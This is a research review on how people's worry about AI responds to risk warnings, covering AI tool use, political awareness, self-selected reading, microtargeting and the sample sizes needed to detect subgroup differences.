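A fall of 0.22 points is small, but it can distort a comparison between trusting and distrustful people if the researcher asks about trust after the message. Suppose the control group and the treatment group each contain 500 trusting people, whose worry averages 3.0 on a five-point scale, and 500 distrustful people, who average 4.0. The treatment group receives a warning that makes everyone in it 0.4 points more worried and leads 100 typical trusting members to describe themselves as distrustful.

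Among readers who still say they trust science, worry averages 3.4, which gives the correct effect of 0.4. But the distrustful group now contains 500 people at 4.4 and 100 newcomers at 3.4, for an average of 4.23, so the warning appears to have raised distrustful people's worry by only 0.23 points. Both groups responded identically, but because some people changed groups, a researcher might wrongly conclude that distrust makes people less responsive to warnings about AI.

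Asking about trust before the message prevents this error but can create another, because the question may prompt people to think about whether they believe scientists just before they read a scientist's message. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking about trust in a separate survey days or weeks earlier.

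## Use of AI tools and response to warnings

People who use AI tools tend to be less worried about AI than people who don't, but we can't infer from this how they respond to a warning. A regular user might dismiss an article about losing control of AI, or might believe it more readily after watching an AI system finish a morning's work in minutes. Few experiments have compared how more and less experienced people respond, and the two that found a difference found opposite effects.

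### Four ways that use could matter

Direct experience could make beliefs firmer, since someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has seen thousands of its answers. One more article, whether alarming or reassuring, should then move them less than it would someone whose opinion is based on a few news stories.

Using AI can also give people a stake in it. A translator who takes on twice as many jobs with the help of AI would lose income if the government restricted it, and so has a motive to find fault with a warning but not with good news about AI. An experiment with both kinds of message could therefore show whether users resist warnings because they have a stake in AI or because they hold firm beliefs, which neither kind of message would change much.

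People who use AI also see it fail. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case has good reason to believe a warning that chatbots give bad medical advice, but may find it harder to believe that such a system could outwit humanity.

Users also see what AI can do, which could make warnings about more advanced systems easier to believe and more personal. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, cites a Pew survey in which roughly three in four employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected a major impact on their own work. It points out that workers often have no firsthand basis for judging what AI means for their particular tasks. Regular use of AI gives workers that basis.

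The table gives the sign of the interaction (users minus non-users) that each account predicts.

| What use does | Predicted interaction | Where it should be clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Makes beliefs firmer | Negative | Any message, including reassurance |
| Creates a stake | Negative, with possible backfire | Warnings that call for limits on AI |
| Reveals failures | Positive | Warnings about errors |
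| Reveals capability | Positive | Warnings about lost jobs or loss of control |

### Who uses AI and who worries about it

In May 2024, Palm and colleagues asked 1,330 American adults how often they used a writing tool such as ChatGPT. They also asked how worried people were about eight possible outcomes of AI development, including election fakes, phone scams and conscious robots. Users scored 0.26 points lower than non-users on the seven-point concern scale, after the researchers accounted for trust in science, gender, education, party and other characteristics. (The label "Used AI Tool" and the margin of error suggest that the figure compares anyone who had used such a tool with people who never had.)

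Users' support for developing AI further was 0.86 points higher, a gap more than three times as large. They were also 0.65 points more inclined to think that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many users therefore seem to share most of the worries but expect more from the technology.

These 1,330 people appear to be the control group from the same researchers' experiment with risk and benefit articles, since the month, sample size and definition of AI all match. If so, the researchers may already have the data to test whether the risk article affected users and non-users differently, as long as everyone answered the question about AI use before reading.

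The gap can be much wider on other questions. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a spring 2025 survey in which 48% of British non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users. In Hungary, the figures were 29% and 16%.

Nobody assigned these people to use AI, so we can't treat the gaps as effects of use. Worried people may avoid the tools. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which relates use to attitudes in Pew data, notes that its own analysis can't distinguish the effect of use on attitudes from the reverse, because it relies on a single survey.

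Education and occupation also affect how much people use AI, and they explain the party gap that Bloom and Makridis found in use at work. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI weekly or daily, but 57% of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. An experimenter who compared frequent users with everyone else would therefore partly be comparing graduates with non-graduates, and a somewhat more Democratic group with a more Republican one. Controlling for education and occupation would account for those differences, but not for curiosity or other unmeasured causes of use.

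Randomly assigning the warning doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a warning adds 0.5 points of worry among unconcerned people and 0.1 among people who are already worried, whether or not they use AI. If 80% of users and 30% of non-users are unconcerned, the warning will add an average of 0.42 points among users and 0.22 among non-users. Both estimates are correct, and a campaign could use them to choose whom to address. But they don't show that using AI makes people more responsive, because the whole difference comes from how worried people were beforehand.

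### What half an hour with ChatGPT did

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an early British experiment that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning ChatGPT use. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes.

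People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the control group to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs, either to technology or to someone better at using it. The researchers had expected using ChatGPT to make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

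Using AI could therefore explain at least some of the difference in worry between users and non-users. On average, seeing what ChatGPT could do did not make people more alarmed. Most of those who used it rated it as useful, and in their comments the group wrote slightly more about AI's limitations than the control group did. They seem to have come to see AI as a handy tool with obvious limits.

The average effect on job fears combines increases in some groups with decreases in others. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group and 14% of the ChatGPT group thought they were likely to lose their job because they lacked technological skills. Among graduates, the figures were 11% and 8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were 13% and 7% among women, and 8% and 10% among men. Haslberger and colleagues made many comparisons like these, so some of the differences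 may be due to chance.

Just 30% of participants used ChatGPT weekly and 23% said they never used it, which suggests that recruiting only account holders did not make the sample unusually keen on technology. The results were similar without the frequent users. Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so it is hard to know how long the reassurance lasted. The technology has also changed. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that tools like ChatGPT were still new in mid-2023, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

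Longer experience with AI may be less reassuring. CleanTechnica's *With wider use the dangers of AI become apparent to more people* (2026) reports Gallup research in which heavy users were more optimistic than other people about AI's effect on their careers, but heavy users in Generation Z were becoming more pessimistic. John Protzko, one of the researchers, suggested that consistent users come to see AI's shortcomings. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that acceptance of AI in Switzerland fell between two surveys, even though generative AI had become far more widespread. News about AI changed over the same period, so neither trend shows that using AI changed people's views.

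### Information for more and less experienced people

The British experiment contained no warning, so it can't show whether users respond to one differently. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use of AI* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to testing this. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, and also varied what the workers read about AI. Working under an algorithm had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, but the information changed those views even when it conflicted with a worker's own experience. This is evidence against the idea that experience stops people from responding to information, although being assigned tasks by an algorithm is quite unlike using a chatbot.

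For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 American adults three short news excerpts in spring 2024. About half read about AI, including what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do with language, and the rest read about other science, including how babies learn to speak. People trusted the language models less than the research on babies, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap did not depend on how much people already knew.

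This is weak evidence that experience with AI makes no difference to how people respond to warnings. The excerpts described advances rather than dangers, and the researchers asked how closely people followed the field, not whether they used AI. They also asked the AI group about AI and the other group about science, so the comparison is between people who know a lot about AI and people who know a lot about science, who may differ in other ways. Only ten people in the AI group rated themselves as experts.

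In the experiment reported in *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, 170 Americans read a short article about either social media platforms where AI agents talk only to one another or people-centred uses of AI. The article about agents made readers see AI as more of an existential threat, and heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the increase. Perhaps these users found it easier to imagine what many agents together could do. The result also fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that a segment they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" is receptive to messages about AI risk.

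There are simpler explanations. If lighter users were more worried to begin with, they had less room on the scale to move up. The control article may have reassured heavy users in particular, which would widen the difference between the two articles for that group. The sample is also very small for comparing the effects on heavy and lighter users. If half the participants were heavy users, each of the four groups contained only about 42 people, and the two effects would have had to differ by around 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

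*Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) found the opposite pattern in a larger experiment with 1,800 people. Political content involving generative AI made people more sensitive to its risks, especially those who knew less about AI. The risks in this study were misinformation and its effect on democracy. People who think they can spot a fake video may feel they have little to fear from one, but Barisione and colleagues warn that they may be overconfident.

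Both results could be right if people's response depends on what the warning is about. Being able to spot fake videos gives some protection against misinformation but none against AI agents that act without supervision. However, the two experiments also used different measures, one of how heavily people use AI and the other of how much they know about it. Battiston and colleagues, whose speeches were about jobs, found no significant difference between people who knew little about AI and those who knew more.

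AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems can do and how they work, should be measured separately from AI use, because a person can use a chatbot every day without knowing how its developers trained it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on health information that measured both. Participants reported how often they used language models and answered factual questions about AI before some of them saw cards explaining the risks, so the cards could not have influenced their answers. However, the literacy score ran only from 0 to 2, which is too coarse to distinguish an informed amateur from a specialist. The experiment also concerned trust in a chatbot's health answers, so it can't show how AI-literate people respond to warnings of catastrophe.

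### Assigning both use and a warning

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned both the use of AI tools and a warning about AI risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest combining an experience like the one in their study with written information. Researchers could randomly assign participants to do a set of tasks with or without AI, then give a random half of each group a warning and the rest an unrelated text. If the warning had a smaller effect on those who had just used AI, using AI would be the cause.

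Varying the tasks would help explain the result. Some participants could get tasks that the AI does impressively well, and others tasks where it makes mistakes they can easily catch. If failures make warnings credible, a warning about errors should affect the second group more. If capability matters more, a warning about loss of control should affect the first group more.

A single session can't create firm beliefs or a financial stake, which take months to develop. To study their effects, researchers could offer randomly chosen light users a free subscription to a capable AI system. Six months later, they could survey both the users who got the offer and those who didn't, and show a warning to half of each group. Some people would ignore the offer, so the researchers would have to compare everyone who was offered a subscription with everyone who wasn't.

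Researchers would probably have to recruit light users because non-users are becoming scarce. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 93% of participants in its online survey used at least one generative AI tool. Most of the non-users had negative opinions of both AI's capabilities and its impact, though hardly any had personal experience to report. Future surveys will also need more detailed questions about use. Palm and colleagues gave respondents no option between "never" and "once a week", and asking only about frequency doesn't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for recipes from someone who lets an AI agent run their inbox.

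## Political awareness and the people most open to persuasion

Most experiments on AI warnings show the message to everyone in the treatment group. Outside an experiment, few people come across any particular article about AI risk, and those who do tend to follow the news closely and may already have firm views. The people who respond most in an experiment may therefore not be the ones the same article would persuade in ordinary life.

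### Receiving a message and accepting it

The best-known account of this problem is in political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller argued that a message can change someone's opinion only if they receive it, that is, encounter and understand it, and then accept it. Political awareness, meaning how much attention people pay to politics and how well they understand it, affects both steps. Researchers usually measure awareness with factual questions about politics.

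People who are more aware receive more messages, but they are also more likely to reject those that conflict with their values or party. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, explains that people resist such arguments only if they know enough to see the conflict. Someone who rarely follows politics might accept an argument for regulating AI without noticing that it clashes with their usual dislike of regulation. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives Zaller's formula:

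probability of change = probability of reception × probability of acceptance once received

Suppose a warning about AI conflicts with the existing views of three groups of people. The figures are invented.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance once received | Change in ordinary life | Change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
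| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In ordinary life the middle group changes its views most, because its members hear a fair number of messages and can't easily argue against them. An experiment that makes everyone read the warning raises reception to nearly 1, so the least aware group changes most, even if the people and the warning are the same. Newcomers also moved furthest in the Harvard audience, where everyone had heard the talk. A campaign that relied on the experiment and bought advertisements for the least aware would get the lowest return.

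Some participants in an experiment skim or misunderstand the text, so reception isn't exactly 1. If the least aware participants do this more often, the experiment will understate how open they are to the argument.

Which group changes most also depends on how much publicity a warning gets. If only a few specialist publications cover it, the probability of receiving it might be 0.01 for the least aware, 0.1 for the moderately aware and 0.6 for the most aware. Their probabilities of changing their minds would then be about 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12, so the most aware would change most. If the warning leads the news for weeks and reception rises to 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the probabilities of change would be 0.56, 0.54 and 0.20, and the least aware would change most, by a narrow margin. The coverage of autumn 2026 may have brought AI warnings closer to the second case.

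Moderately aware people are the easiest to persuade only when a message is unwelcome. If the warning suited all three groups and each accepted it with a probability of 0.8, the probability of changing their minds would rise with awareness, from 0.16 to 0.40 to 0.72. Zaller therefore expected an evenly matched public debate to divide the most aware people most, because they hear both sides and mainly accept their own side's arguments.

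### When people choose what to read

Getting people to receive a message can be by far the harder step in persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points among people who watched a video or talked to a chatbot, and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

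The researchers then bought ads from Meta offering people a dollar to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had the same lasting effect as in the experiment, average support among everyone who saw the ad would rise by only about 0.04 points. Chen and colleagues also asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

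People who avoid political messages may still be open to persuasion. In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from the conservative Fox News, the liberal MSNBC or the Food Network. Half the participants then chose an article, and the other half received one at random. The Fox articles argued against legalising marijuana, the MSNBC articles argued for it, and the Food Network articles were about grocery shopping.

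De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues assigned people an article at random. Among those who would have preferred the Food Network, reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people 4 points more conservative on a 100-point scale. The effect was 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox, and smaller and statistically insignificant among those who preferred MSNBC. The researchers conclude that partisan news is most likely to persuade people who would rather read entertainment. The difference between 4 and 3.5 points is too small to show that this group is easier to persuade than people who prefer Fox, but the experiment does show that political articles can persuade people who would have skipped them.

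When participants could choose which article to read, those who picked Fox were 16 points more conservative about marijuana than those who picked MSNBC. Most of that gap must come from differences between the people who chose each article, since the articles themselves had much smaller effects. A survey that found more worry among readers of AI warnings would have the same problem, because people who were already worried may be more likely to read them.

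Lin and Tung (2025), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, found that people did change their beliefs substantially more after reading vaccine reports they had chosen. They asked 1,066 people in Taiwan which of five COVID-19 vaccines they wanted to read about, then gave some participants the reports they wanted and others reports on vaccines picked at random. People mostly wanted to read about vaccines they already considered effective. Chosen reports still had a larger effect when the researchers accounted for how far each report differed from what the reader had believed.

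The two experiments may differ because the vaccine reports could help people make a decision. The study took place in November 2021, when many people in Taiwan were still deciding on a second dose, whereas few readers of the marijuana articles had a decision to make. For most people, a warning about extinction is probably more like the marijuana articles, though a report on which jobs AI will replace may be more like the vaccine reports, at least for a student choosing a career.

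If people respond more to warnings they choose to read, an experiment that assigns people to read a warning will give the wrong estimate of its effect on both its usual readers and the public. Suppose 10% of people would choose to read an article and become 0.6 points more worried, while the other 90% would become 0.2 points more worried if they had to read it. The average effect in the experiment would be 0.24 points. Once published, the article would raise worry by 0.6 points among its readers but by an average of only 0.06 points across the population.

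### Tests of Zaller's model on trade and war

Zaller's reception step has held up better than his acceptance step, although the tests concern older political issues. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) studied Canada's 1988 election, which turned on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. Pollsters interviewed 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. In the most aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30% in the least aware third.

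Dobrzynska and Blais then looked only at people who knew the parties' positions. The more aware among them were no better at matching their view of the agreement to their party and values, although according to Zaller they should have been. Among people inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell by 66 percentage points over the campaign at the lowest level of awareness and by 55 at the highest.

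The test may have been unfair to the model. Zaller thought less aware people accept unwelcome messages because they don't realise the messages conflict with their views. Anyone who knew where the parties stood already had much of the information needed to notice a conflict, so the low-awareness voters in this comparison were unusual. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a heated campaign, voters who receive the parties' messages can connect those messages to their values. They also object that the model is hard to refute, because its predictions depend on how intense and familiar an issue is, and researchers can decide that after seeing the results.

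Enns argues that awareness might matter less than Zaller thought, because opinions follow the balance of the messages people receive rather than their number. Suppose the news contains 20 alarming stories about AI and 10 reassuring ones. Someone who takes in 90% of them gets 18 alarming stories and 9 reassuring ones, and someone who takes in 10% gets 2 and 1. Both get twice as many alarming stories as reassuring ones, so their opinions should shift together when the balance of the news shifts.

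Enns found that the most and least informed Americans changed their views on the Vietnam War and defence spending at the same time and in the same direction. Coppock found similar parallel movement in experiments. But Enns used trends in opinion, so he couldn't control what anyone heard, and he relied largely on education as a measure of awareness. His argument is also about averages. The opinions of less aware individuals should vary more, because a person who hears only three stories could easily hear three alarming ones by chance.

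In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still considers the core of his model sound but thinks his book overstated how far political leaders shape public opinion. He cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. If a party leader began warning about AI, supporters might report much more worry in surveys without giving AI more weight when they vote.

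### Three groups that people call the middle

Campaigners often call persuadable people "the middle", but this can mean people with middling awareness, people with middling opinions or people with no settled view. Zaller's prediction is about people with middling awareness. A machine learning researcher who knows the arguments well and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has a middling opinion but is highly aware. Someone who rarely follows the news may feel certain that AI will destroy humanity, perhaps because of films.

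People with moderate views don't seem especially easy to persuade. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, moderates responded less than opponents to videos in favour of raising it. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested arguments on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found similar effects among participants who had opposed the position beforehand.

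People with no settled view are hard to identify because they can still choose an answer to a survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people answer from whatever thoughts come to mind, including those the questionnaire has just raised, and that most answers don't express a true attitude. A person who has never thought about AI risk might therefore choose the middle of a scale one day and a higher answer the next, after reading a warning, perhaps only because the warning was fresh in their memory.

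A second survey some weeks later can help separate a lasting change from a passing thought. In the immigration experiment, the effect fell from 13 points to 5, which suggests that much of the first effect was temporary, though people may also have been persuaded and then forgotten the argument. Offering "I haven't thought about this" as an answer before people read anything would identify some of those without a view.

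### Returns to targeting

Even if a campaign could identify the most persuadable people, the gain might be modest. In the example above, if the three groups are the same size, a message sent to everyone has an average probability of 0.21 of changing someone's mind. Sending it only to the middle group raises this to 0.30, so the campaign changes about 40% more minds per person reached. That advantage would disappear if finding and reaching those people cost over 40% more per person, and it would shrink if the campaign put some people in the wrong group.

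Campaigns can also tailor their messages to each person, though the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found in four studies that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. They estimate that replacing a typical match with a perfect one would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements.

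Experiments on political attitudes have found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages with and without information about the reader. Both persuaded people, but the tailored messages did no better than the best general one. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage from tailoring.

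In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues personalised chatbot conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model each person's initial attitude and their explanation of it. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation had a small effect compared with the size of the model, its later training and the rhetorical strategy it used.

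Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of persuasiveness rarely matched actual effects. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Ratings can't explain all of the disagreement, however, because *Tailored to you* also describes a study by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles increased their willingness to pay or donate.

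Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched advertisements with less well-matched ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with the strongest general message. An advertisement written for another kind of person may work badly, which would make a matched one look better by comparison. A campaign warning about AI would probably gain more from finding one argument that works well for most people than from writing a version for each personality.

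### Jobs, children and extinction in a ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find persuasive messages about AI risk and the audiences most receptive to them. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 of these questions, which let the researchers score every message against the others.

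Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", accounted for much of the poor score for mental health.

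Forcing people to choose avoids a weakness of rating scales, on which participants can give everything a high score. But the resulting scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so the lowest-scoring message could still have made people much more worried, and the highest-scoring one could have had no effect. The survey had no control group that answered questions about AI without seeing a message, so it can't measure a treatment effect or contradict Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk raise concern.

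People may also choose a message because they already agree with it. Someone who has worried about losing their job for a year would probably pick a message about jobs, even though they would learn nothing new from it. A campaign that chose its messages based on these preferences might repeat what its audience already believes.

There is also reason to doubt that messages about jobs would lead to the most action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a speech about lost jobs had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition. A different message about jobs might do better than that one speech, but participants' predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than what people do after reading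 a message.

### Choosing people who are already concerned

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for an audience in their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Participants placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 questions about AI and the wider world, and a statistical model grouped people with similar answers into 20 segments. The researchers selected five segments, and recommend two of them in particular. Members of all five were more concerned about aspects of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

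The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically but worry about their jobs. They are highly educated, follow the news and join protests much more often than average. The 31.2 million "World Guardians" are somewhat older and worry more about society than about their own work. They vote and sign petitions at high rates, and 60% think there is too little AI regulation.

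Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise and especially receptive to messages about everyday harms. The researchers selected them because the survey showed that their members were concerned and politically active. The survey doesn't show that a message would change these members' views more than anyone else's, because it didn't compare members who saw a message with members who didn't. The later ranking of messages used a separate American sample and reported results by characteristics such as age and vote, not by segment.

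Zaller's model gives some reason to expect the opposite. People who follow the news closely have probably seen many warnings about AI already, and those who found them convincing have less room to become more worried. A World Guardian who already wants stricter rules may need only an invitation to sign a petition. An organisation that wants signatures could reasonably start with these segments, but one that wants to change minds would have to test its messages on people the selection left out, including those who rarely read about AI.

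## How far subgroup estimates can be trusted

An experiment can show convincingly that a warning about AI raises concern on average but show very little about whose concern it raised. Each subgroup contains only part of the sample, so its estimate is less precise, and a comparison of two subgroups includes the random error in both estimates. Nearly every claim about who responds to AI risk information depends on such a comparison.

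### Why comparing groups takes so many people

Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them read a warning, and answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For the average of n answers, its square is 1/n. Each half of the sample has N/2 people, so the squared standard error of its average is 2/N. Adding the two gives 4/N for the difference between the averages, so the standard error of the average effect is 2/√N.

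Now suppose the sample also divides equally into Democrats and Republicans. The interaction uses four averages, one for readers and one for non-readers in each party. Each average comes from N/4 people and contributes 4/N to the variance. The total variance is 16/N, so the standard error is 4/√N, twice that of the average effect in the same sample.

With 3,000 participants, the standard error is 0.037 for the average effect and 0.073 for the difference between the parties. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the usual significance threshold plus another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed that threshold. An experiment with 3,000 people can therefore detect an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations,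 which is typical of persuasive messages in Coppock's research, but a difference between the parties would have to be about 0.20. If a warning moved Democrats by 0.15 and Republicans by 0.05, the experiment would fail to detect the difference more than two-thirds of the time.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains a rule of thumb for this problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up the difference takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

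The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction, based on whether the effect in one group is weaker, absent or reversed, and on how large the separate effects are. The examples below all have an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations, which takes about 3,100 people to detect.

| Effect in one half | Effect in the other half | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
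|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 50,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 12,500 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 3,100 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 800 |

A message that strongly polarized two halves of the population would thus be fairly easy to detect, provided the researchers had measured the characteristic that divides them. Modest differences are much harder to detect. The five large studies of AI messages that included Americans had about 35,000 participants in total, too few to detect the interaction in the first row even if every study had tested the same message.

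### Three hundred dismissive people

The problem is worse for small groups. If 300 of the 3,000 participants are dismissive of AI risk, the standard error of the message's effect on them is 2/√300, or about 0.115. An effect would have to be about 0.32, roughly three times the typical effect, to be detectable with 80% power. If the warning really backfired by 0.10 among these people, the experiment would produce a significant result only about 14% of the time.

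Adding more people who aren't dismissive barely makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference between the 300 dismissive people and the other 2,700 is 0.122, and it would still be 0.115 if the second group were infinitely large. To detect an effect of 0.10 among the dismissive, researchers need about 3,100 of them. If one person in ten is dismissive, researchers would have to screen about 31,000 people with a short survey and invite the dismissive ones back.

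Researchers can gain some precision by asking about worry both before and after the message. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the random variation in the second, so 300 people provide as much precision as about 590 would without the adjustment. The smallest detectable effect falls from 0.32 to 0.23.

### Lucky results

Comparing groups on five characteristics, such as age and party, for each of four outcomes requires 20 tests. Even if the message affected everyone identically, each test would have a 5% chance of looking significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%.

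The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. With 3,000 people, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect then rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Hoes and Gilardi, who preregistered 69 hypotheses, published p-values both with and without an adjustment. In one of their experiments, existential risk headlines seemed to make people think AI was also more capable of causing immediate harms, but the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.22 after adjustment.

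No statistical correction can account for comparisons that researchers made but didn't report. Gelman complains that in weak research, interactions offer "a way out" when the main effect doesn't appear, because there's nearly always some group in which it does. Research on backfire effects fits this worry. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, researchers who reported that correcting misinformation backfired because it challenged people's worldview had found this only in subgroups, and the subgroups differed from study to study.

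A significant result from a weak test is also likely to be too large. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. The estimated interaction has to overshoot the true value to reach significance, and Gelman calculates that significant estimates in this case average more than three times the true value. If the true difference between the parties were 0.05, significant estimates would average about 0.17.

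Gelman and Carlin, in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend estimating this exaggeration in advance, along with the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign. If the true interaction were 0.05, roughly 4% of significant results would have the wrong sign in a sample of about 3,100 people. If it were only 0.01, about a third would, so a significant finding that the warning worked better on Democrats would be weak evidence that it did.

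### Comparing p-values instead of effects

Suppose a warning raises concern by 0.15 among 1,500 Democrats (p = 0.004) and by 0.08 among 1,500 Republicans (p = 0.12). Chance could easily have produced the difference between these effects, which is only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.073 (p ≈ 0.34). But because only the effect among Democrats is significant, a journalist might report that the warning works on Democrats but not on Republicans.

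Experienced researchers make this mistake too. Gelman gives two examples in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a talk by a leading political scientist and a paper by a psychologist. Even very different p-values may not indicate different effects. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he compares a result of p = 0.005 with one of p = 0.2. If the two estimates come from identical experiments, they are only 1.53 standard errors apart, and the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times as large as either one's. The difference is therefore about 1.1 times its own standard error, well short of significance.

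*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* contains a milder case. The interaction between outreach by AI and perceived AI risk was −0.15 for willingness to participate (p = 0.034) and −0.11 for another outcome (p = 0.051). The intervals (−0.30 to −0.01 and −0.22 to 0.00) almost entirely overlap, so the results don't show that risk perception matters for the first outcome only, even though only the first p-value is below 0.05.

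### What "no significant difference" leaves open

If an experiment with 3,000 people finds exactly the same effect in both parties, the 95% interval for the interaction still runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. With an average effect of 0.10, the true effects could be 0.17 in one party and 0.03 in the other. A small study that finds no significant interaction will therefore seem to support parallel persuasion whether or not the theory is right.

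Researchers can help by reporting the smallest effect their study could have detected. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which describes an experiment on AI agents instead of people, does this for its null results. In a hard version of the task, the typical error started at 0.28 and the smallest detectable improvement was 0.38, so the experiment couldn't have reliably detected even a change that made the agents perfectly accurate.

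An equivalence test requires researchers to show that two effects are similar, rather than assume it unless the data show a difference. Before collecting data, they set a margin for the largest difference they would treat as negligible, such as 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the interaction lies inside that margin. This is impossible with 3,000 people, because the interval would extend from −0.12 to 0.12 even if the estimate were zero. The study would need about 13,700 people for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the effects are the same. A margin of 0.20 would require only a quarter as many, but the researchers would then be treating an effect of 0.20 as practically the same as no effect.

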